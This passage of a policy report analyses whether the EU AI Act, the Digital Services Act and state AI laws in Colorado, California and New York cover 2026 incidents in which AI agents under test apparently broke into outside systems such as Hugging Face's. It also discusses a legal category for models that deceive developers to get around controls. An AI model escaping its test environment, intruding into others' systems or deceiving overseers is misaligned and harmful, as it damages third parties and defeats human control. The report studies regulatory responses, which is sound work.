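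The Commission, however, says that the Act's duties on the most advanced models run from "the start of its large pre-training run", the first and longest stage of training, until the company retires the model. Several provisions support this. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. This duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply until the model went on sale.

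The code of practice for general-purpose models is more explicit, though it cannot widen the Act's scope. The code's signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, undertake to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models.

On the Commission's reading, whether the Act's duties apply to a test can depend on whether the company sells the model. If a company already sells a model in the EU and its AI agents break into a website during new tests, the duties apply, because the exemption covers only activity before the model goes on sale. If the break-in happens before release and the company starts selling the model six months later, the Commission's reading is that the duties covered the test all along. If the company abandons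 the model instead, it may never have had those duties, even though the test and the damage were the same.

The hardest case is a model that a company keeps for its own use. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) points out that an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face breach, according to OpenAI's technical report. Andrš argues that the Act may cover such models and that companies cannot assume they are exempt just because they never released them. Andrš thinks this matters especially where AI systems help to build their successors, since companies often do that work with unreleased models. Internal use can also last a long time, as with GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it.

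The Act has a separate trigger, "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for the company's own use in the EU. Pistillo notes that the Act does not restrict this to systems that outsiders use, so an agent that a company gives to its European staff could count. But this trigger covers only systems, meaning finished software, and not models. It also requires use in the EU, while the largest developers do much of their research in the United States. Another clause covers systems whose output is used in the EU. A lawyer could argue that this includes an attack on a German website, though "use" does not normally describe damage that nobody requested.

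Recital 97 may help the Commission more. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but cannot override its articles. Under Recital 97, the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. By implication, they can apply to other internal uses. A model that writes much of the code for a company's next commercial model might be essential to a product. An agent that gets into a site holding personal data might affect people's rights. The company could reply that a security test is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights, and that the accident doesn't change the test's purpose.

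Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Recital 25, on the artificialintelligenceact.eu site, adds that other AI systems remain subject to the Act when used for research. An ordinary coding agent is therefore not exempt just because scientists use it.

Pistillo tries to reconcile all these provisions by reading the Act as applying once a company puts a model to work internally, unless the model exists only for scientific research. Testing before that point would fall outside the Act. Whether the Act covers the 2026 incidents would then depend on whether each model was still only being tested or staff were already using it for other work, which outsiders can't easily tell.

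The incidents might fall within scope if they counted as "testing in real world conditions", which the testing exemption does not cover. An accidental escape fits that category badly, even if it reaches a real company's servers, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory that a company runs to gather data and check that a system meets the rules.

The Commission has a good case for models that are on sale in the EU or later go on sale there, but a weak one for models that a company tests and then discards. AFP reports that two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face breach. If one of them was already on sale, the Commission could build its case on that model and perhaps avoid the harder dispute at first.

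### Requests for information, but no proceedings yet

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

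Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, external testing and monitoring models after release. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The Commission separately asked for missing summaries of training data.

On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recall as a last resort. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents, but the office found them insufficient. In October it sent both companies formal requests about the incidents. That month it also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss of control, how well people can still monitor new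 models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor.

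On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission's spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was "currently assessing" the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had not announced any proceedings, evaluations or fines under the rules on models.

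That is not slow compared with EU data protection cases, some of which took more than four years. But the Italian regulator used an emergency power against ChatGPT four months after its release. The Commission now has a similar power to order interim measures. To use it, the Commission would have to state that a company had apparently broken the Act, which would mean taking a position on the Act's scope that the company could challenge in court.

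### Whether the Commission lacks powers or staff

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that at a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen repeated the Commission's position that it needs no new law. Commission officials took a similar position in May, when members of the European Parliament called the rules inadequate for models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually capable at cyberattacks. In Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, a senior official described the EU's cybersecurity framework as "designed to be future-proof", but accepted that talks on a new cybersecurity law might identify gaps, including some on AI.

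Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the powers are sufficient. He told Soares that the office can get access to models, order changes and ultimately recall a dangerous model from the EU market, but he thinks the office lacks "political backing, resources, and technical expertise". The staffing figures support him, but the powers he describes are limited because a recall affects only a model that is on the market.

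Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a weakness even where a model is on sale, because he expects companies to say that they have fixed the problem or have shut down and replaced the model. He would rather the office check whether companies keep their promises under the code of practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also wants regulators to say which safeguards they might require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem.

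Axel Voss, a German conservative member of Parliament, criticises the Commission for failing to keep pace with AI. Uuk told Jahangir that Voss finds enforcement of the Act too weak and thinks companies do too little to avoid losing control of their models. In a debate in October, Voss proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before AI systems enter the market. Compulsory testing would reveal more about models before release, but the 2026 incidents happened during testing, so his plan would also need rules on how developers run the tests.

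In an open letter, three civil society groups, including Pour Demain, first ask for full enforcement. The Act's heaviest duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves, so the groups also want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, such as how much computing power they used or how a model performed in an evaluation. Uuk reports that the groups also call on the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed.

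Enforcing the Act first would help clarify what it covers, since nobody yet knows how a court would read it. A decision against OpenAI or Anthropic would force the Commission to explain its reading in detail, and an appeal would test that reading in court. But if the EU courts eventually decided that the Act does not cover unreleased models, legislators would start work on the gap years after the incidents that exposed it.

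Other legislators oppose any further rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, told colleagues who wanted more regulation that they were living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones.

### Compensation for victims

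A fine punishes the company but does not compensate the organisation whose systems its agent entered. Benifei makes this point, and several members of Parliament want to revive the AI Liability Directive for this reason. The directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who sued over harm from AI. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the harm. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

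Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal in October 2026. He said that the Commission had supported the directive, but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He also said that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some of the same issues.

The revised directive covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and does not require claimants to prove fault. But only individuals can use it, mainly for injury, damage to their property or the loss of data they do not use for work. A company such as Hugging Face would have to sue under national law. Manufacturers also have a defence if they did not put the product on the market. Gori asks whether a developer should avoid liability by saying it never wanted its model to get out, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent that.

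Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compares AI companies with the maker of a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, who has to pay for the damage. That comparison is fair for a model on sale, but the 2026 incidents are more like a fire that starts in the charger factory and burns the house next door. The neighbour has a claim under ordinary negligence law, whether or not the factory had sold anything. A similar claim against an AI developer is hard to prove because only the developer has the records of what its agent did and why.

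Reviving the AI Liability Directive in its old form would only partly help. Its presumption required a breach of some duty, and its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems. If the AI Act imposes no duty during testing, the claimant has to find one elsewhere.

### The Digital Services Act as another route

About six months before it could enforce the AI Act's rules on models, the Commission used a different law against one AI risk. In January 2026 it began investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over sexualised images that people made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

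The heaviest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, which makes it eligible. Designated companies must assess each year how their services could harm minors, public health or elections, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for breaches of the rules on models.

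As in Britain, ChatGPT can fall under an older category because of its search feature. Designation can address harm to people who use the chatbot, such as a teenager who asks it about self-harm, without any change to the AI Act. It would not have covered the breach of Hugging Face, because a test inside OpenAI is not a service to the public.

### What guidance can settle and what needs an amendment

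The Commission could settle many questions with guidelines. It could state that the duties cover tests of any model that a company sells in the EU or later sells there, and explain when internal use counts as placing a model on the market. It could also define which intrusions companies must report and what containment it expects during tests. Providers would have reason to follow these guidelines because the office that issues them also decides whom to investigate.

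Guidelines do not bind the courts, however, and a company could challenge any fine based on them. The case might also end before a judge rules on scope. If OpenAI or Anthropic offered commitments and the Commission made them binding, they might run safer tests, but other developers would learn nothing more about what the Act requires. The Irish data protection authority's agreement with X over Grok had the same drawback.

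The EU would have to amend the law to cover every model that a company never sells. Legislators could add a sentence applying the duties on systemic risk from the start of training, whether or not the company releases the model. Pistillo notes that California's 2025 law on advanced models already mentions internal use. The EU would also have to decide which foreign tests to cover. An accident in an American laboratory that harms only an American company has little to do with the EU, unless the developer also sells models in the EU. In November, the Commission asked where the incidents had affected the EU, which suggests that it sees this problem too.

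The Act's remedies would also need attention. Withdrawal and recall don't help when a model is not on sale, and the Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a test or a training run. The Commission can ask for mitigation after an evaluation, and a court might accept that this includes a pause in testing. Otherwise, its main leverage is over the company's other models sold in the EU. Compensation for organisations that an agent has attacked also needs legislation, from either the EU or each member state.

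The existing duties on models could continue while legislators negotiated an amendment limited to these points. The amendment could also pass quickly, as the Omnibus did. But the Commission would have to propose it, and in December 2026 the Commission still held that the Act is sufficient.

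## State AI laws in Colorado, California and New York

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so states have written their own. Colorado passed a broad law on automated decisions in 2024 and replaced it two years later, before any of it took effect. California passed a much narrower law on the most advanced models in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. New York passed a similar law, agreed to amend it when the governor signed it, and gave a new state office power to write rules.

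### Colorado's 2024 law and the governor's doubts

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was meant to stop software from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. JD Supra's *Colorado’s First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* explains that it covered any AI system that makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in it. For example, the developer of software that ranks job applicants had to describe the training data and known risks, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the software might discriminate. An employer using the software had to run a risk-management programme, assess the software every year, tell applicants about it and offer an appeal. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Colorado Sun (2025) gives the maximum fine as $20,000 per violation.

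Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". In a letter to legislators, he complained of a "complex compliance regime", according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. He feared that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation and wanted a federal law instead. If none came, he wanted legislators to amend the bill before it took effect in February 2026. The attorney general's office, by contrast, had testified that the bill contained too few guardrails.

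The sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, had written the bill to match one in Connecticut, but Connecticut's governor threatened a veto and Colorado went ahead alone. Companies therefore had little reason to start spending on compliance with a law that no other state had and that the governor who signed it wanted to change.

### The 2025 postponement

In June 2024 Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised in a joint letter to address the complaints. A task force made recommendations, but the bill that followed failed in the 2025 session. One lawyer cited in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* (Andrews, 2025) said it failed because developers and the businesses using their software could not agree on who should be responsible for a model after its release.

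Polis then added the law to the agenda of an August 2025 special session he had called mainly to repair the state budget. He argued that the law should be simpler and cheaper to implement. School boards said they could not afford to comply by February, and the Boulder Chamber said some businesses were pausing expansions. Four consumer and labour groups, including Consumer Reports and the state's AFL-CIO, opposed any delay. They wrote that technology companies had "moved the goalposts" during negotiations and that "delaying implementation would reward these tactics".

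Rodriguez offered a lighter law, and by Sunday 24 August he seemed to have a deal. It collapsed the next day over joint and several liability, which would have let a victim recover full damages from either the developer or the business using the software. Technology companies said no other state had such a rule for AI. Without a majority for the bill, Rodriguez reduced it to a delay of the 2024 law from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 2, as The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 law with Rodriguez, took her name off the bill in protest.

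### The 2026 replacement

Governor Polis appointed a working group in October 2025, and its March 2026 proposal became law almost word for word (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). Before legislators voted on it, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law. The federal Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law compelled discrimination by race and sex (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026). In a joint motion with xAI and the department, Attorney General Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules (StateScoop, 2026). On 27 April a magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties for any violation up to 14 days after the court's ruling on an injunction, which left the law's June start date with little practical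 effect (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The bill repealed the 2024 provisions and replaced them with new ones that take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 Act will not take effect, so the state has never enforced any of its duties.

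The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the yearly assessments. An employer that uses ranking software must still tell applicants about it and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the part the software played. The applicant can have wrong data corrected and can request a review by a trained person with authority to overrule the software, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

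Victims cannot sue under the new law, but they can still sue under older discrimination law, and courts will divide liability between the developer and the business according to fault. Neither can shift its liability to the other by contract, except that a developer can protect itself against uses it never intended. These rules settled the dispute that had wrecked the 2025 deal, mostly in the developers' favour.

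At the Senate hearing, the state's technology and hospital associations, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability coalition supported the bill. Consumer Reports, a communications workers' union and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no witness against it. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, stressed in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill repealed much of the 2024 law and delayed the rest.

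The consumer groups' 2025 warning was largely right, because the delay gave industry time to remove the duties it disliked most. But few of the people who had to carry out the 2024 law defended it, and its replacement, which passed almost unanimously, is less likely to need another rewrite.

The dispute has since shifted to the attorney general's rules, which are due on 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 more months after the final rules. Weiser's department had offered only a non-binding promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

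These rules can also affect the law's scope, because the law covers software that "materially influences" a decision and the attorney general may define that phrase, including by presumption. The U.S. Chamber objects that the draft presumption goes beyond the statute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives the department $46,190 for all this work, assuming it needs two-fifths of one extra employee.

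### California's law on frontier models

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million (McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025)). A laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue would be exempt from those duties, regardless of how capable its model is.

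Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases a new one, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

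These duties began on 1 January 2026. The law could start so quickly because it covered a handful of companies, several of which had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and because no agency had to write rules first. California's privacy regulator and Ofcom both took years to write theirs.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass as an amendment and the governor must sign. Because an ordinary California bill takes effect the following January, a recommendation made at the start of 2027 would normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest. The bill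 Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold by regulation.

The public can see little of how the law worked in 2026. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. Outsiders can compare a company's published framework with its conduct, but they cannot easily tell whether it failed to report an incident. Enforcement depends heavily on what the attorney general learns from companies and from employees, whom the Act protects if they report dangers.

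### Models that stay inside the company

The duties in California's law apply to anyone who trains a frontier model, or has started to, even if they never sell it. The EU's AI Act is less clear on this point, and lawyers in Brussels were still disputing it in 2026, a year after the California legislature settled it. Under the California law, a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also submit summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state, by default every three months.

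The law does less well on the AI agents that got into outside organisations' computers during tests in 2026. The Act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

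A break-in at a site such as Hugging Face injures nobody and costs far less than a billion dollars, so only the last category could apply. Even then, a company could argue that its agent was following a badly contained assignment and deceived no one. The law therefore covers the developer and the unreleased model, but probably not most of the events that alarmed people in 2026. The department doesn't have to examine this gap in its yearly review, which concerns the models and companies the law covers, not the types of incidents.

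The penalties are also light. A million-dollar penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up. The EU's rules on models allow fines of up to 3%. The Act gives the state no power to stop a test.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes in a second bill, called a chapter amendment. Hochul complained in a memorandum that the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's.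 MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, accepted much of the California text but kept several of his own provisions.

The amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced thresholds based on the cost of computing with a $500 million revenue test and lowered the penalties (National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026)). The Senate passed it 58 to 1 in January 2026, and Governor Hochul signed it on 27 March. The duties start on 1 January 2027. Like California's, they include publishing risk frameworks and reporting incidents, and most of them fall on the largest developers.

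The amendment also created an office with power to write rules in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. If incident reports turn out to be too vague to use, the office can specify what they must contain without a new law. It probably cannot change the revenue threshold, which is in the statute. New York borrowed definitions from California, so if California changed them after its first yearly review, the two laws would differ until New York's legislature acted.

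### A broad law, a narrow law and a law with a rule-writer

| | Colorado | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | May 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Changed before its duties began | Postponed in 2025, replaced in 2026 | No | Amended in March 2026 |
| Duties begin | January 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Months from signature to first duties | 31 | 3 | 12 |
| Main subject | Software used in important decisions about people | The most advanced models | The most advanced models |
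| Who can add detail by rule | Attorney general | Nobody, for the three reviewed definitions | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

California's speed is weaker evidence for narrow laws than it appears, because part of it came from requiring little. Companies that already published safety frameworks lost little when the state required them. Colorado's law would have cost employers, landlords, hospitals and schools money, and all of them had lobbyists or voters behind them. The narrow laws also leave out the uses of AI that most people are likely to encounter, such as landlords' screening software. Coloradans have waited more than two and a half years for any new protection in those uses.

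Reopening New York's law did less damage than reopening Colorado's because the governor and the legislature agreed on the changes before she signed it. Companies knew within weeks roughly what the final text would be. Colorado's governor signed the law without settling the changes, so every interest group had a reason to keep bargaining.

Colorado also passed a separate act on chatbot safety in 2026 without reopening its law on automated decisions. The attorney general is writing rules for both together. Because the acts are separate, a dispute over chatbots need not reopen the duties on hiring software.

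### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, which makes the scope of all three states' AI laws uncertain. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. EPIC has contested each federal move since, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

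In June, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, the Trump administration was still targeting Colorado's 2024 law in a proposal, although the state had repealed it two months earlier (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

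By early December Congress had not overridden any of the three laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory but thinks a federal standard could follow. Companies in Colorado and New York have to prepare for duties that begin on 1 January 2027 without knowing whether Congress will suspend those duties soon afterwards.

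## Where the cases agree and where they differ

Legislators in Colorado and Britain both reopened their laws, with very different effects on enforcement. Colorado replaced its AI law before any company had to follow it, while Britain is widening a law that its regulator already enforces. The table covers all eight cases, with a separate row for each of the three states' AI laws.

| Case | Agreed | First duty in force | First penalty or order | What changed | Who could change it | Existing duties suspended? | Direction |
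|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US swaps | December 2000, reversed July 2010 | End of 2012 | Uncertain | Whether regulators could cover swaps | Congress | CFTC lost its fraud powers in 2000 | Narrower, then wider |
| Bank capital | July 1988 | End of 1990 | Uncertain | Risk weights, models and ratios, five times | Basel Committee, then EU legislators or US agencies | No | Both |
| EU data protection | April 2016, replacing a 1995 law | May 2018 | January 2019, first large fine | Penalties, supervision, foreign companies | EU legislators | No | Wider, but a 2025 proposal is partly narrower |
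| California privacy | June 2018 | January 2020 | August 2022 | New rights, new agency, types of data | Legislature, voters, agency | Only new regulations, 2023–24 | Mostly wider |
| UK online safety | October 2023 | March 2025 | October 2025 | Power to add AI chatbots | Parliament, then ministers | No | Wider |
| EU AI Act, uses of AI | December 2023 | February 2025 | None by May 2026 | High-risk dates, bans | EU legislators | No, the high-risk duties had not begun | Both |
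| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | December 2023 | August 2025 | None by early December 2026 | Nothing | EU legislators, and the Commission for the threshold | No | Unchanged |
| Colorado AI law | May 2024 | January 2027 | None | Almost everything | Legislature | No, none had begun | Narrower |
| California frontier law | September 2025 | January 2026 | None known | Nothing | Legislature | No | Unchanged |
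| New York frontier law | December 2025 | January 2027 | None | Thresholds, penalties, a new office | Legislature and governor | No, none had begun | Mostly narrower |

Bank supervisors usually deal with a capital shortfall privately, so the Basel rules have no clear first penalty. The date of the first penalty under the swaps rules is uncertain because regulators phased those rules in over a decade.

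Eight cases can suggest explanations but can't prove them. They are well known because something went wrong or caused a dispute, so the sample leaves out laws that legislators passed, enforced and never argued about again. A federal agency in Washington and a committee of central banks in Basel also work under very different constraints. Nobody can observe what would have happened in August 2026 if the EU had kept its original date for high-risk AI. The causation may also be reversed, because legislators tend to postpone laws that nobody is ready to enforce.

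### Whether reopening delayed enforcement

Reopening a law delayed enforcement most clearly when legislators postponed start dates that had not yet arrived. Colorado's first duties will start 11 months later than the 2024 law set, and the AI Act's duties on listed high-risk uses will start 16 months later than first planned. Those 16 months are a fifth of the 80 months between the Commission's proposal and the new date. The other 64 months went to negotiating the original Act and giving companies time to prepare.

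Where older duties stayed in force, the effect was much smaller. The best example is Ofcom, which was enforcing the Online Safety Act while the government took the power to widen it. Ofcom (2025) reports that it opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps between March and October 2025. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA?* reports that Ofcom had issued five fines by early 2026, the latest of £800,000. The proposed extension gave none of those companies a reason to stop complying, and nothing suggests that it distracted the regulator.

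Older duties are a good substitute for new rules only while they still work. American banks had a capital requirement throughout the long argument over Basel II, but by then the largest had learned to avoid much of it. Swaps had no older duties to cover them after 2000, so they went without rules while Congress waited.

Enforcement was also slow when legislators left a law's text alone. The GDPR applied 25 months after adoption, and its first large fine came eight months later, though nobody amended it in that time. The Online Safety Act's first main duties took effect after 17 months, and a fine followed seven months later. California amended its privacy law early and repeatedly. Its first duties took effect after 18 months, and a penalty followed nearly 32 months later. The amendments may not be the cause of California's longer delay, since most of the state's later cases concerned the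 right to opt out, which every amendment kept, though legislators did bar enforcement for the first six months.

### Studies of postponement and compliance

The most relevant studies of how postponement affects compliance come from tax, medical billing, accounting and company reporting. Those fields are quite different from AI, but the studies include data on what people did after a government moved a deadline.

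The largest dataset is in *Do Deadline Extensions Encourage Tax Filing?* (Chattha, 2020), which uses all 11.4 million income tax returns filed in Pakistan from 2007 to 2017. On the theory that individuals and unincorporated businesses needed more time, the tax authority extended their deadline 31 times in those years, giving them an average of 66 extra days a year. Companies got three extensions and about five and a half extra days a year, so Chattha could use them as a comparison group.

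Individuals put off filing by 88% of the length of an extension, and unincorporated businesses by 70%. Individuals were also 4.5 percentage points less likely to meet the extended deadline, and businesses 1.1 points less likely. The extensions brought in no additional filers. People who had received an extension before learned from the experience and filed later in subsequent years.

Chattha does not claim to have proved causation. There are no data from before 2007, so no one can check whether companies and individuals behaved alike before the extensions became routine. The lesson also applies only partly to AI rules. A taxpayer already has the form and knows what to write on it, while the maker of hiring software in 2026 had no approved standard to follow. Extra time is more useful to someone who is waiting for instructions. The finding about learning is more worrying for legislators, because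 it suggests that a second postponement does more damage than the first.

Surveys of American health care also found that preparation slowed after a deadline was postponed. In 2014 Congress delayed the switch to ICD-10, a new set of diagnosis codes for medical bills, by a year to October 2015. That August the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange, an industry body, surveyed 514 organisations. Two thirds of the hospitals and doctors' practices had slowed their preparations or put them on hold, according to Health Data Management's *Survey Shows Providers Making Little ICD-10 Progress* (2014). About half blamed uncertainty over future delays, according to Healthcare Dive. AJMC's *Providers Falling Behind on ICD-10 Readiness* (2015) reports that the share of providers testing the codes with outside partners had fallen from 35% to 25% by early 2015.

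*ICD-10 and the Provider* (2014), a presentation to the federal advisory committee NCVHS, called ICD-10 "the code that cried wolf" because doctors had stopped believing it would take effect. Even so, 47% of the answers in its survey were that providers had continued to prepare.

These surveys are weaker evidence than the tax data. The later survey had more than twice as many respondents, so part of the fall in testing may only reflect who answered. More respondents also complained of competing priorities than of further delays. The switch went ahead in October 2015 without the serious disruption the industry body had warned of. After the postponement, people seem to have wasted much of the extra year but still complied in the end.

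One postponed duty never took effect for small American companies. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to report on whether their company's accounting controls work, and requires an outside auditor to check that report. The largest companies started in 2004, but regulators repeatedly postponed both duties for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. Those companies began making their own reports at the end of 2007, and more than a third reported that their controls were ineffective, about twice the share among larger companies in their first year. In 2010, before the audit duty had begun for them, the Dodd-Frank Act, which also brought swaps under regulation, permanently exempted nearly 6,000 small companies from it.

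Small companies' accounts improved once the lighter duty applied. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compared companies worth less than $150 million with slightly larger ones that already had to follow both parts. The likelihood of a material misstatement fell significantly more among the newly covered companies. This suggests that the years of delay harmed investors, and that a duty can be worth having without its most expensive part.

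Investors' reactions don't settle whether the delays were harmful. Espahbodi and Espahbodi (2019), in *The impact on stock prices of deferral and elimination of internal control*, found that small companies' shares did worse than expected around the postponements and the exemption, but other researchers measured gains when regulators announced some of the extensions.

In 2025 the EU gave many companies two more years before they had to report on their environmental and social effects. PwC (2025) surveyed 496 companies that had reported or planned to report under the EU's rules or international standards. Among those planning EU reports, about 40% said they would use the delay and a similar share said they would keep to the original date. KPMG (2025) surveyed companies soon after the Commission proposed the change and found that 12% had stopped their reporting projects and 22% had paused them.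 Both firms sell help with such reports, and both recorded what companies said they would do. Still, the results suggest that when a rule is postponed, some companies carry on and others wait.

### What decided the direction of change

Amendments usually went in the direction sought by whoever asked for them. Companies asked for a delay to the EU's high-risk rules and got it, and they got most of what they wanted in Colorado. California voters widened the state's privacy law after a campaign by one wealthy advocate. But those who asked for an amendment did not control everything in it, because others can add to a bill once it is open to changes.

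Recent scandals helped people who wanted more rules. Congress regulated swaps after AIG's collapse, and Britain and the EU both acted within months of the Grok images. But the effect of a scandal can be weak or temporary. In October 1998, the month after Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed, Congress stopped the CFTC from writing new rules on swaps. Private banks had paid for the fund's rescue, which may explain why there was so little public anger. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, American regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks, but less than three years later they proposed lower ones.

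The 2026 intrusions by AI agents have not yet led to a wider law either. The Grok images harmed women and children whom voters could easily picture, while the agents mostly broke into companies' computers. Legislators may care more about that difference than about the size of the risk.

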